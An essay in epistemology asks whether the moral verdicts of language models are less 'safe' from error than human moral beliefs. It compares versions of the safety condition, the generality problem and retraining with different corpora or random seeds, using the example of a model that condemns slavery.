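# Are AI moral beliefs less safe from error than human moral beliefs?

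## What is the safety objection to AI moral knowledge?

The safety objection to AI moral knowledge is an argument that language models cannot know moral truths, even when they answer moral questions correctly. "Safety" here is a term from epistemology, the study of knowledge, and has little to do with AI safety. Roughly, a belief is safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong about the matter. Suppose a language model answers that slavery is wrong, but its developers could have trained it on other text, such as a library that slaveholders had picked, and this variant would have answered that slavery is permissible.

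According to the safety objection, a model's moral verdicts depend on its training text, the people who rated its answers and its random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. If the text, raters or seed had been somewhat different, the same sort of training could easily have produced a false verdict. Even a true verdict is therefore true by luck, so it is not knowledge.

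The reply is that people's moral views also depend on their culture, parents and era. Someone who grew up among slaveholders, for example, might well have thought slavery permissible. If this kind of dependence rules out moral knowledge for the model, it should also rule it out for the person who asked the question.

Philosophers know the safety objection to human moral knowledge well. *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (Williamson, 2022) rejects the objection that we would have approved of slavery if we had grown up in a society that did, partly because a flat-earth upbringing would just as surely have changed our minds about the shape of the earth. The objection to AI moral knowledge is newer, and no published work seems to compare the two, so a comparison has to draw on work written for other purposes. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five philosophical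 definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model might meet, but safety is not among them. One condition, meant to capture Williamson's view that knowledge has no simpler ingredients, is that the model's "knowledge bank" includes the claim. This leaves open how easily a false claim could have been there instead.

The variant that approves of slavery is imaginary, but some real models have been trained on text other than the modern web. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. Luo, Shinnick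 and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on text from 1700 to 1913 and describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview".

None of this work shows a model defending slavery. English writing from before 1931 includes abolitionist tracts as well as defences of the slave trade, so talkie may well condemn slavery. The closest work to a moral comparison is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), in which talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified the same contested situations as good, bad or neither. Each of 240 participants tried to predict the answers of one of the two models. Those assigned to talkie were afterwards less inclined than the others to think that people in the past were more moral than people now. But this finding is about the participants, and the two models differ in size and later training as well as in the date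 of their text.

### Moral realism and necessary moral truths

The safety objection assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. On this view, slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it. If its wrongness depended only on a society's attitudes, the variant's answer might be true relative to the slaveholders' attitudes, and it would be hard to say that either model had made a mistake. The objector therefore accepts that "slavery is wrong" is a moral truth and disputes only whether a model knows it. Williamson makes the same assumption in arguing about human knowledge.

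Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists think they are ordinary facts that experience and science can investigate, such as facts about what makes people suffer or flourish. Non-naturalists think wrongness is a property of its own kind, and most of them think it causes nothing. On this view, a whipping causes pain, and seeing it may cause a bystander to judge that slavery is wrong, but the wrongness itself causes neither the pain nor the judgment.

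This makes moral knowledge look precarious even before we consider upbringing or training. A person's belief that it is raining is normally an effect of the rain, which helps explain why such beliefs tend to be right. If wrongness has no effects, the accuracy of moral beliefs needs some other explanation, whether they came from a parent or from a training run.

Williamson is not persuaded that causal idleness would by itself put moral truths out of reach, because most epistemologists have given up the idea that knowing a fact requires causal contact with it. He also doubts that moral truths are causally idle. Suppose that a good candidate for a cause is something whose presence or absence correlates closely with that of the effect. Then the wrongness of an act may be a better candidate for the cause of someone's belief that it was wrong than the act's exact physical details, because slightly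 different details would have left the same belief in place. Williamson grants that the relation between causation and this kind of correlation is controversial. The argument also helps only if people's moral beliefs already match the moral truth over some range of cases, which a safety objector doubts.

Realists of both kinds usually hold that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. Particular moral claims, by contrast, are often contingent. For example, it was wrong of a certain planter to buy a man in 1820, but the purchase might never have happened. The usual argument that the principle behind this judgment is necessary starts from a premise that almost everyone accepts, which is that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.

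Let D be a complete non-moral description of the purchase, including its surroundings and consequences. If the principle "any act that fits D is wrong" could have been false, there could have been an act that fitted D and was not wrong. The planter's act fits D and is wrong, so the two acts would differ only morally, which the premise rules out. The principle therefore could not have been false. A short principle such as "slavery is wrong" takes more argument, because D may contain details that matter, but realists generally hold that it could not have been false either. A few philosophers, including Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, deny that the premise holds for every possibility. Even if they are right, a world with different moral principles would presumably be very remote.

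Because slavery is necessarily wrong, its moral status is the same in all the cases that matter, and a mistake about it can come only from a change in the believer. The belief "slavery is wrong" could never have been false, so a careless definition of safety would count it as safe even if the believer had formed it by tossing a coin. But the believer could have gone wrong by forming a different belief on the same question, as the variant did.

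### How a model comes to give moral verdicts

Developers train a network on a very large corpus of text to predict each token from the tokens before it. They adjust the network's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This yields a base model, which continues text and does little else. A passage about slavery can continue in many ways.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, gives examples of such continuations. The researchers prompted two of the models with a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller, with 107 million parameters, continued in the style of a newspaper column and produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger, with 349 million, imitated a demographic study and made up the numbers. Given a neutral news opening,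 the larger model wrote a birth notice. The sample shows that a hostile prompt naming the topic can elicit the prejudice, but not how often it would appear without such a prompt. Continuing a newspaper column is also different from giving a verdict, a settled answer to a moral question.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers used simple linear methods to identify broad moral categories in a network's internal activity. These results suggest that models can learn moral abstractions from large amounts of text without explicit moral instruction. The paper also notes that training on mostly English text can tilt models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

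Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Developers usually start by training it on example requests paired with suitable replies. Somebody has to write or choose those replies, and they can give the model a moral outlook. Levine and colleagues took their examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, encyclopedias and collections of fables, because ready-made modern examples would have given talkie modern knowledge and expectations. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a reply only if its words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". For some dialogues, they copied speeches from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864.

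Comparisons usually come next. Raters, who may be people or other models, look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers can then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the standard version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either, and a two-point lead raises the chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. If raters prefer answers that condemn slavery, those answers score well and the model learns to give them. The formula doesn't distinguish true answers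 from popular ones, so it rewards true answers only to the extent that raters prefer them.

Some developers also write down principles for the model to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. A model can then judge or revise answers using these principles, doing some of the human raters' work, though people still have to decide what the principles are.

Talkie shows how a rater's outlook can influence a model. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare talkie's responses and trained talkie directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The developers then trained talkie further on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and an earlier,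 smaller version answered in listicles after this stage. The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, so it may have had little effect on talkie's moral verdicts. Still, if the finished talkie condemned slavery, it would be hard to say how much of that came from books from before 1931.

The seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, affects several of these steps. In the first stage of training, it determines the network's initial weights, which make up most of its parameters, and the order of the training text. Later, it affects the order of the example answers and which of many possible replies the model produces for scoring. Two runs with the same corpus, raters and principles but different seeds will end with different weights. The resulting models may still agree about slavery, but only experiments can show how often such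 models agree.

### What it means to say that a model believes something

Safety is a property of beliefs, so an argument about whether a model's verdicts are safe assumes that the model has beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers grounds for this assumption. If a system consistently gives the same answer to a question, this suggests that it has a belief, which is true or false depending on whether the answer is correct. If the answer changes with the wording, the system has no stable belief and is closer to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", the state of people who have no definite view but lean different ways depending on the context. Chalmers also distinguishes a standing belief, which a person keeps while asleep and a network would store in its weights, from a judgment active at a given moment.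 A verdict on slavery would be a standing belief, since training leaves it in the weights and a question brings it out.

Fierro and colleagues define belief for a language model more formally, as high confidence in a claim relative to its rivals. Their stricter version also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. A model that condemned slavery in general but found no fault with a particular slave-owner would fail the stricter test. Most people would fail it too, because they seldom see everything their opinions imply.

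Some philosophers object that beliefs are mental states and that language models have no minds. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers replies with a broader category of attitudes, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, in some sense. Such attitudes can still help to explain what a system does, and he calls the ones models have "quasi-beliefs". Another objection is that models learned to predict words and so do not value truth. Chalmers answers that later training rewards true answers, and that good prediction may itself require mostly true beliefs about the world. This answer is more convincing for geography than for ethics, because raters can look up the capital of France but must rely mostly on their own opinions to judge a moral question.

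The main doubt is whether AI moral beliefs are stable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the beliefs of language models depend on context far more than those of people or animals do. Changing the prompt easily alters them, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A model that condemns slavery in an ordinary chat might defend it after a prompt that sets the scene in Charleston in 1850, and it would be unclear whether its belief had changed or it was only acting, a question that does not arise for an actor who plays a slaveholder on stage. If models have no settled moral beliefs at all, they fail to know that slavery is wrong for the simpler reason that they do not believe it, and the safety objection is not needed.

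Anyone arguing about safety therefore has to assume, for the sake of argument, that a model's verdict is a belief, at least when the model gives the same answer across ordinary rewordings of the question. This is fairly easy to accept for slavery, where present-day models would presumably give the same answer however the question is worded, but harder for euthanasia or eating meat.

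## When is a belief safe?

Epistemologists proposed the safety condition to explain why some true beliefs are not knowledge. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone glances at a clock that reads twelve and believes it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Almost everyone agrees this person does not know the time, because they could easily have looked a minute earlier and been wrong.

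### Four versions of the condition

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard turned this thought into a requirement for knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares their versions. In Sosa's 1999 version, a belief is safe if the person would not hold it unless it were true. The belief must be true in every close case in which the person holds it on the same basis. A close case is a possible situation similar enough to the actual one that an error in it would count against knowledge.

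To judge whether a belief is safe in Sosa's sense, we have to look at all the close cases in which the person holds it. On David Lewis's account of "would" statements, we would look only at the closest such case. If the person actually holds the belief, that is the actual case, so every true belief would count as safe.

On Williamson's (2000) version of safety, someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. The similar case may involve a slightly different claim or a slightly different basis. Suppose someone judges by eye that a tree is 412 inches tall and happens to be right. They do not know its height to the inch, because they could easily have said the same of a tree an inch taller. Whether two cases are similar enough may depend on whether we think the person knows, so Williamson does not offer safety as a test we could apply without any prior sense of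 who knows what. Anyone who argues that a language model's beliefs are unsafe therefore needs some further reason to count the model trained on the slaveholders' library as a similar case.

Williamson allows no errors in close cases, however rare those errors are. He argues from how we ordinarily talk about danger. If a man is safe from being shot by each of his enemies, and by anyone else, then he is safe from being shot. This would not follow if "safe" meant "at small risk", because small risks add up. If a thousand independent dangers each have a one in a thousand chance of happening, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) calls safety "modal, not probabilistic", meaning it depends on what could easily have happened rather than on how likely it was to happen.

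Pritchard starts from an account of luck, on which an event is lucky if it happens but fails to happen in close cases with the same relevant starting conditions. A journalist whom a sniper narrowly misses is lucky in this sense, and so is a lottery winner. Someone who loses the lottery could easily have won, since only a few balls had to fall differently. This helps to explain the case Silva uses to introduce safety in *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*. A ticket-holder who has not heard the result, but believes from the odds alone that the ticket lost, is almost certainly right and still does not seem to know it.

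In 2009, Pritchard required a belief to stay true in all the very closest cases and in most other nearby ones, so he tolerated a few errors at some distance, where Sosa and Williamson tolerate none. He later came to think that the condition should be about risk instead of luck. Pritchard (2020) explains in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology* that if knowledge required a true belief not to be lucky, it would be threatened whenever the person could easily have formed no belief at all. Yet cautious people often hold back from forming beliefs and still know things when they do form them. The risk that matters is the risk of a false belief. So a language model's verdict about slavery would not be unsafe just because a variant of the model had no settled view.

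Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, define safety in a way that suits moral beliefs better. In their first formulation, our belief that P is safe if we could not easily have had a false belief as to whether P, using the method we actually used. ThePhrase "as to whether P" means that the definition counts the error of the model trained on the slaveholders' library, provided that the case is close and the method is the same. Sosa's condition would ignore that error because it covers only cases in which the person still believes P. The safety objection to AI moral knowledge needs a definition like Clarke-Doane and Baras's.

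Piller (2017), in *Beware of Safety*, draws a related distinction between a belief that is safely true and a believer who is safe from error. A belief can be safely true because the world could not easily have made it false, even if the believer is hopeless at answering the question. Piller argues that we should care only about being safe from error, since we want to get the right answer, whatever it is.

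Safety replaced an older condition, sensitivity, which Robert Nozick made popular in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. To test this, we consider the closest case in which the belief is false, however remote. My belief that I am not a brain in a vat is insensitive, because such a brain would believe the same thing, but it may well be safe, because no such case is close. A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. Suppose that Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to give her temperature correctly, and that in the closest case in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is sensitive but unsafe, because in other close cases she trusts a false reading. Sensitivity is of little use for assessing beliefs in basic moral truths. If those truths are necessary,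 then on the standard account any belief in them is sensitive, however the believer formed it.

### Changing the fact and changing the belief

Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that a true belief can be unsafe because the fact could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, or because the belief could easily have been different while the fact stayed the same. The stopped clock is an example of the first, since the person would still have believed that it was noon if they had looked at the clock a few minutes later. For the second, they imagine a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite. Someone who took it and ended up with the true belief could easily have ended up with the false one.

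Some moral beliefs are unsafe because the facts could easily have been different. Silva considers objective act consequentialism, the theory that an act is wrong if some alternative would have had better consequences in the long run. An act's effects over centuries may depend on tiny accidents, so if this theory is true, an act that is wrong could easily have been right. Silva concludes that consequentialists almost never know whether a particular act would be wrong, even when its immediate effects are terrible. Many consequentialists reply that distant effects tend to cancel out.

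The belief that slavery is wrong avoids this problem if slavery is necessarily wrong, because then only the belief, and not the moral fact, could have been different. The pill is therefore a better comparison than the clock for the safety objection. If the random seed alone decided whether a model condemned slavery or approved of it, training the model would be much like giving it the pill.

Part of the question is also empirical. A moral fact, such as that slavery is wrong, stays fixed, so only beliefs about it can vary. We can test whether they do by training a model again with another seed, or by comparing people who grew up in different places.

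### Which other claims have to be true?

To be safe, a belief must come from a method that could not easily have led to error on the same question or on similar ones. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine people who work out tips with rules that are generally unreliable but correctly give 20% of $9.98 as $2.00, to the nearest cent. (A rule that makes every tip $2.00 would be one example.) These people could not easily have got this sum wrong, because the rules always give the right answer to it. But they do not know the answer, since they could easily have used the same rules on a different bill and been wrong. Clarke-Doane and Baras therefore revise their definition so that a belief that P is safe if the believer could not easily have had a false belief as to whether Q, by the same method, where Q is P itself or any claim similar enough to it.

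A moral verdict can be lucky in the same way. Suppose a model has learned to call a practice wrong whenever most of its training text condemns it, and most of the text condemns both slavery and interracial marriage. The model is right about slavery and could not easily have been wrong, because the text would have condemned slavery in every close case. But the same method leads it to a serious mistake about interracial marriage. If the two questions are similar enough, that mistake makes its verdict on slavery unsafe.

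Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that they have no helpful answer to the question of how similar is similar enough. Pritchard at first avoided the problem by applying his condition only to contingent truths. He later extended it to every belief the person might have formed on the same basis, as Hirvelä (2019) recounts in *Global Safety*. Williamson also requires the other claim to be close to the original one, but doesn't say exactly what makes it close.

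Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, suggests that claims are related if they answer the same question. On this view, a correct "yes" is unsafe if the person could easily have wrongly said "no", but the view leaves open which question they were answering. Ball discusses a man called Sam, who picks a number and checks it on a calculator so broken that it calls every number prime. If Sam's number is prime, he could not easily have been wrong about "Is this number prime?", but he could easily have been wrong about "Which numbers are prime?" by picking a number that isn't. A model that condemns slavery might likewise be answering "Is slavery wrong?" or "Which practices are wrong?", and its verdict may be safe as an answer to the first question but not the second.

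A safety test that includes too many claims would rule out ordinary knowledge. Bernecker (2020) objects to global versions of safety for this reason in *Against global method safety*. In one of his cases, Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a match ended, and he correctly tells her it was a tie. The customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores, and he could easily have given her a wrong score instead. Mia still seems to know that the match was a tie. Similarly, a model could judge well whether slavery was wrong even if it often misjudges how much compensation the descendants of slaves should receive.

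Zhao argues in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that no way of choosing the similar claims will give the right result every time. He supports this by comparing two people who rely on what someone else tells them.

Roger has a friend, Novak, who works for the British intelligence service MI6. Novak is reliable on every topic but one. He wrongly believes that MI6 keeps a secret collection of living brains in vats. To protect the secret, he tells Roger that no such collection exists. Roger believes him and is right, but only because Novak's lie cancels out Novak's mistake. Zhao thinks this kind of luck rules out knowledge. But Roger could not easily have been wrong about the brains, since nobody has the technology to keep them, and Novak would have told him the truth about anything else to do with MI6. The only false belief Roger could easily have formed is that Novak believes what he said.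 To count Roger's belief as unsafe, we have to treat "Novak believes that there are no brains" as similar to "there are no brains".

In the other case, Stella, a creationist, teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She prepared the lesson from reliable books, and her school requires her to tell pupils that she believes what she teaches. Most philosophers who discuss such cases think the pupils know what she taught them. But the pupils could easily have believed, falsely, that Stella believes it too. If claims about what the speaker believes are similar enough to count, the pupils' belief about evolution is unsafe and they do not have knowledge. If they do not count, Roger's belief is safe, and the safety condition cannot explain why he lacks knowledge.

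The dilemma is serious for anyone who hopes to explain every luckily true belief in terms of safety. It is less serious for someone who, like Ball, claims only that knowledge requires safety. They can leave out claims about the speaker and say that Roger's belief is safe but falls short of knowledge for some other reason. The safety objection needs only the weaker claim that knowledge requires safety, because the objection is an inference from a lack of safety to a lack of knowledge.

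The objector still has to decide which moral questions are similar to the question about slavery. Serfdom seems similar enough, but euthanasia probably isn't. If every moral question counted, hardly anyone would know that slavery is wrong, because nearly everyone could easily be mistaken about some moral question. We also have to use the same range of questions for models and people. It would be unfair to doubt a model's belief about slavery because of its mistakes about euthanasia while excusing the same mistakes in its users.

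### Why the method matters

A grandmother sees that her grandson looks healthy and believes he is well. Suppose he could easily have been ill, and that if he had been, his parents would have kept him at home and told her he was well so she wouldn't worry. She would have believed them, so there is a close case in which she has a false belief about his health. But she can see that he is healthy, and it would be odd to deny that she knows it.

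Nozick used this case to improve his sensitivity condition, and Clarke-Doane and Baras apply the same lesson to safety. The grandmother forms her belief by looking at the boy, but if he were ill, she would form the same belief by trusting his parents. Only errors she could easily have made by looking at him count against the safety of her actual belief, and there may be none.

Whether a belief is safe can therefore depend on how we describe the method used to form it. Hirvelä gives the example of Tom, who feels feverish and takes a thermometer at random from a full box. It correctly reads 38.2 °C, but Tom does not realise that all the other thermometers in the box are broken. If his method is to use this particular thermometer, his belief is safe because the thermometer works, but if his method is to use a thermometer from the box, his belief is unsafe because he could easily have picked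 a broken one. Hirvelä thinks that Tom clearly does not know his temperature, so the narrow description must be wrong here. But a very broad description, such as "using an instrument", would put almost all measurement in doubt. Epistemologists call the problem of choosing how broadly to describe a method the generality problem, and nobody has found a solution that most of them accept.

The objection to AI moral knowledge faces the same difficulty. An objector will say that the actual model and the one trained on the slaveholders' library both learned their beliefs from text. A defender can answer that learning from a broad corpus and learning from a biased one are as different as looking at a child and listening to his parents.

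### Stability is not safety

A verdict is stable if it stays the same across close cases. Safety also requires truth. As Ball notes, the actual case is always close to itself, so a false belief is never safe. Stability is easy to confuse with safety because an unstable verdict often looks like a lucky one.

Suppose a developer repeats a training run a hundred times with different seeds, and all hundred models answer that slavery is permissible. That answer is very stable, but it is wrong. The same goes for a society that raises all its children to approve of slavery. If nobody in it could easily have thought otherwise, their agreement shows how thorough their upbringing was, but it is not evidence that they are right.

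A verdict may be stable and true but still unsafe. The diner who works out every tip as $2.00 gives a stable answer that is correct for a bill of $9.98 but wrong for most other bills. If all hundred models condemned slavery because they condemned whatever their training text condemned, their verdict might be unsafe for the same reason.

Variation does not always make a verdict unsafe. If eighty of a hundred close variants of a model condemn slavery and the other twenty have no settled view, the verdict varies, but none of the variants has a false belief about slavery. The eighty might also give different reasons, some stressing slavery's cruelty and others the loss of freedom, and both reasons could be right. The verdict is unsafe only if some of the variants give a false answer to this question or one very like it.

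Outright contradiction is different. If ninety-seven models say slavery is wrong and three say it is permissible, then, given moral realism, at least three are mistaken, whichever side is right. Suppose slavery is wrong and all hundred models are close cases that use the same method. On Williamson's view, the three errors make the verdict unsafe for the other ninety-seven as well. Pritchard could still call it safe, as long as the three mistaken models were not among the very closest cases.

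Retraining a model and comparing the results can therefore provide more direct evidence against safety than for it. If the retrained models contradict one another, some of them must be wrong, even if we cannot tell which. Agreement shows at most that their verdict would be safe if it were true and if the models also did well on similar questions. Someone who already doubts the verdict therefore has no reason to be reassured when more models reach it.

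## Which other lives and training runs count as close?

Errors count against knowledge only if they occur in close cases. Anyone who makes the safety objection therefore has to show that a model trained on a library slaveholders picked is closer to the actual model than a brain in a vat is to an ordinary person.

Williamson's schema for close cases starts with a believer S who comes to believe a claim p, or goes on believing it, in a way w. In a close case, a similar believer S* comes to believe, or goes on believing, a similar claim p* in a similar way w*. If p* is false in any close case, S does not know that p. S*, p* and w* are often the same as S, p and w, but they need not be. The schema doesn't fix how similar they must be, and the standard may be stricter for some beliefs than for others.

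Williamson had people in mind, so applying his schema to language models extends it, but nothing in it restricts S to human beings. Whether S is a person or a model, we have to ask how similar the believer, the method and the claim must be for a case to count as close.

### Does a retrained network have to be the same model?

Suppose a developer trains a network twice, changing only the random seed, and the first network condemns slavery while the second approves of it. Someone could defend the first network's belief as safe from error by saying that the second is a different model, so its mistake is no more relevant than a stranger's. This defence depends on counting the networks as two models, and it is hard to see what could settle that. Their weights differ throughout, but they have the same architecture, the same training text and perhaps the same name.

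Williamson's schema doesn't require us to decide whether a model from another training run would be the same model, because the believer in the other case (S*) only has to be similar to the actual believer (S). The same goes for people. Philosophers disagree about whether a child with your genes who grew up on a plantation in 1800 would have been you. Whatever the answer, the child's false beliefs can count against the safety of yours if the child is similar enough to you.

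It is harder to say which similarities matter. Weights are a poor guide because we can reorder the units in one layer of a network, along with their connections, without changing any of its answers. A short run of extra training might also reverse a verdict on slavery while barely changing the weights. Verdicts are a poor guide too, because if a variant counted as dissimilar whenever it disagreed about slavery, no disagreement could ever make the belief unsafe. It seems more sensible to compare whatever helps to produce the verdict, such as a network's architecture, learning rule, training text and feedback, or a person's inherited dispositions and experience.

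In *The Fragile Estate*, Srinivasan (2013) considers which human lives are too distant to matter. Darwin speculated that if human beings grew up as hive-bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Srinivasan finds it more plausible to dismiss a life in which she was one of these bee people than one in which she was Chinese. The bee person would have a different evolutionary history and probably different emotions, while the Chinese variant would have the same kind of mind but different neighbours. By this standard, the slaveholders' model is more like the Chinese variant, since it has the same architecture as the actual model but learned from different human writing.

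A small cause can still lead to a very different life. Naqavi imagines the philosopher Alvin Plantinga as a three-year-old in a Michigan orphanage in 1935. An American Christian couple and an Iranian Shia couple both want to adopt him, so they toss a coin, and the Christians win. The coin could easily have landed the other way, but a Plantinga raised in Iran would have differed from the actual one in language, country, religion and most of what he had read. A developer could also toss a coin to choose between two training corpora.

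A case might count as close because it would have taken little to bring it about, or because the believer in it is much like the actual one. The phrase "could easily have been wrong" suggests that a small cause is enough. Williamson's schema compares believers and their methods, which suggests that if a coin toss decided someone's upbringing, the upbringing matters more than the toss.

### One belief, many methods

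The generality problem, of how broadly to describe a method, affects moral beliefs as much as thermometer readings. Srinivasan points out that the narrowest descriptions fail as badly as the broadest, because if a method covers only the belief itself, every belief absurdly counts as reliable.

Suppose a woman believes that slavery is wrong, and her method is to apply the judgment she now has. That judgment is then held fixed, and only passing things can vary, such as her mood or the wording of the question. Similarly, if a model with the same belief uses the method of answering with the weights it had when training stopped, only the prompt and the random choice among likely words can vary. With the methods described this way, both beliefs are probably safe if they are true.

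If her method is instead to absorb the views around her, a slaveholder's child uses the same method and ends up with a false belief. The corresponding method for a model is to train a given architecture with a given learning rule on whatever text and ratings the developer supplies. The slaveholders' model was trained the same way. Described like this, neither her belief nor the model's looks safe.

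Any comparison has to hold the same things fixed for humans and models. We can easily use the narrow description for ourselves and the broad one for models, because we know our own moral beliefs from the inside, as judgments we make, but read about a model's as products of training. Someone who says "I can see that slavery is wrong, but the model only repeats its training" makes this mistake.

The narrow description, applying the judgment you now have, is sometimes too generous. It also fits someone who has taken the pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite. That person may give the same answer all day, but if they are right, it is pure luck. The broad description, absorbing the views around you, is sometimes too strict, because it also fits how most people learned the shape of the earth.

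Williamson prefers to describe methods narrowly, with the believer's surroundings included, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on safety explains. Suppose you infer that two colleagues are married because they wear rings, but only one wears hers reliably. Williamson counts the two inferences as different methods, even though you reason the same way both times. He also thinks counting flashes of light after drinking ordinary orange juice is a different method from counting them after drinking juice that contains a tasteless mind-altering drug. If he is right, learning from a broad corpus is probably a different method from learning from the slaveholders' library, even with the same learning rule.

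Two training runs with the same text and raters but different random seeds seem to use the same method, even when the method is described narrowly, because neither run has better sources than the other. An error that would arise with only a change of seed therefore counts more against the safety of a model's moral beliefs than one that would arise only with different sources.

Bogardus (2013), in *The Problem Of Contingency For Religious Belief*, distinguishes passively accepting what one learned as a child from thinking for oneself. He finds it plausible that someone who believed racial intolerance is wrong merely because adults had said so would not know that it is wrong. But he thinks it more realistic that people believe this through rational reflection, which cannot easily go wrong. Reflection might also make moral beliefs safer from error in models that reason through a question before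 they answer.

But reflection has to start from what already seems obvious, which depends partly on upbringing. Educated defenders of slavery wrote treatises on it and still reached the wrong conclusion. Unless reflection usually corrects bad starting beliefs, the life of a slaveholder's child who reflects still counts as close.

Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to settle such disputes. People who think they have knowledge will say that those who went wrong used a different method, and sceptics will say they used the same one. She thinks this is worse for the sceptics, because they are trying to change people's minds. But with AI, the sceptics' opponents often have to do the persuading, because a company that wants people to rely on its model's moral verdicts has to give them a reason to.

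### Is good training harmless luck?

Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, distinguishes luck in being able to know something from luck in being right about it. A woman happens to glance down just as a sniper fires, so the bullet misses her, and she notices that her socks don't match. She is lucky to be alive and therefore lucky to know anything, but she is not right about her socks by luck, because she got a good look at them. If she had correctly guessed the colour of the next visitor's socks, she would have been right by luck, and she would not have known.

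According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, Peter Unger made a similar point in 1968. One kind of luck he considered harmless is luck in having the mental abilities that knowledge requires. If a bullet enters someone's head but misses the regions needed for thought, they are very lucky to be able to think, but they can still know that someone shot them.

A good upbringing may be this harmless kind of luck. Suppose a woman's parents taught her to notice suffering and to treat like cases alike. She was lucky to have such parents, but given what they taught her, it may be no accident that she is right about slavery. A model may likewise be lucky to have the developers it has, but once they have trained it, it may not need further luck to get moral questions right.

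Bogardus supports this with the example of a bridge. Some teenagers try to damage it with explosives, but their matches are wet, and you drive across later that day. The bridge could easily have been dangerous, but it was sound, so you crossed safely. In a second example, about belief, a villain poisons the world's water with a drug that ruins people's faculties, and a nurse gives the only dose of antidote to one newborn. If the child had been born somewhere else, she would have grown up with many false beliefs, but her faculties are still reliable. On this view, training a model is like building the bridge, and asking it a question is like driving across.

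This works only if training, unlike the pill, produces an ability and not just an answer. The difference should show up on unfamiliar questions. Someone able to recognise this kind of wrong would condemn a form of bondage they had never heard of, and would judge a case differently if the relevant details changed. Someone who had only learned the sentence "slavery is wrong" might not object to debt bondage under another name. We can ask both models and people such questions. But we need to know the right answers to mark the test, so it will not persuade anyone who also doubts human moral knowledge.

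Pritchard discusses a case from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh that bears on training that nearly went wrong. You drink a glass of pure water beside someone who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into your glass. Neta and Rohrbaugh think you know that the water is pure. Pritchard disagrees, because you could easily have been drinking the toxin without noticing. Williamson counts drinking pure water and drinking doctored water as different grounds for belief, so the near miss need not threaten your knowledge.

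Suppose a vandal almost slipped a million pages of pro-slavery writing into a model's corpus. Following Williamson, we could say that training on those pages would have been a different method. Pritchard's verdict on the water doesn't automatically apply here, because the toxin would have made your belief false by changing the water, whereas the pages would have changed what the model believes. But his reason was that you could easily have been wrong without noticing, and that seems true of the model too.

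Developers can also protect a model by testing it. If they would have discarded any model that approved of slavery, the one they released could not easily have approved of it, however often their training runs went wrong. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* describes a similar case. You look at the only real barn in a district full of fake ones, but an angel would have removed any fake before you could look at it. Pritchard would attribute the safety of your belief entirely to the angel. Hawthorne replies that much of it still comes from your eyesight, because you would not mistake the sky or your shoes for a barn.

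A model that has passed its developers' tests may also deserve some of the credit for its verdicts. But the tests protect it from moral error only if the developers are right about morality. Developers who approved of slavery would discard the models that condemned it. If the model's actual developers could easily have approved of slavery, the model could easily have done so too, despite the testing.

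### What if the variant means something else by "wrong"?

If the slaveholders' model says "slavery is not wrong", it is mistaken only if it means by "wrong" what we mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on safety gives a simpler example, in which "bald" means having fewer than twenty hairs and Jackson correctly believes that Pollock, who has nineteen, is bald. If the word could easily have meant having fewer than eighteen hairs, Jackson could easily have been wrong to think "Pollock is bald". That sentence would have expressed a slightly different claim, but Williamson's schema allows for that.

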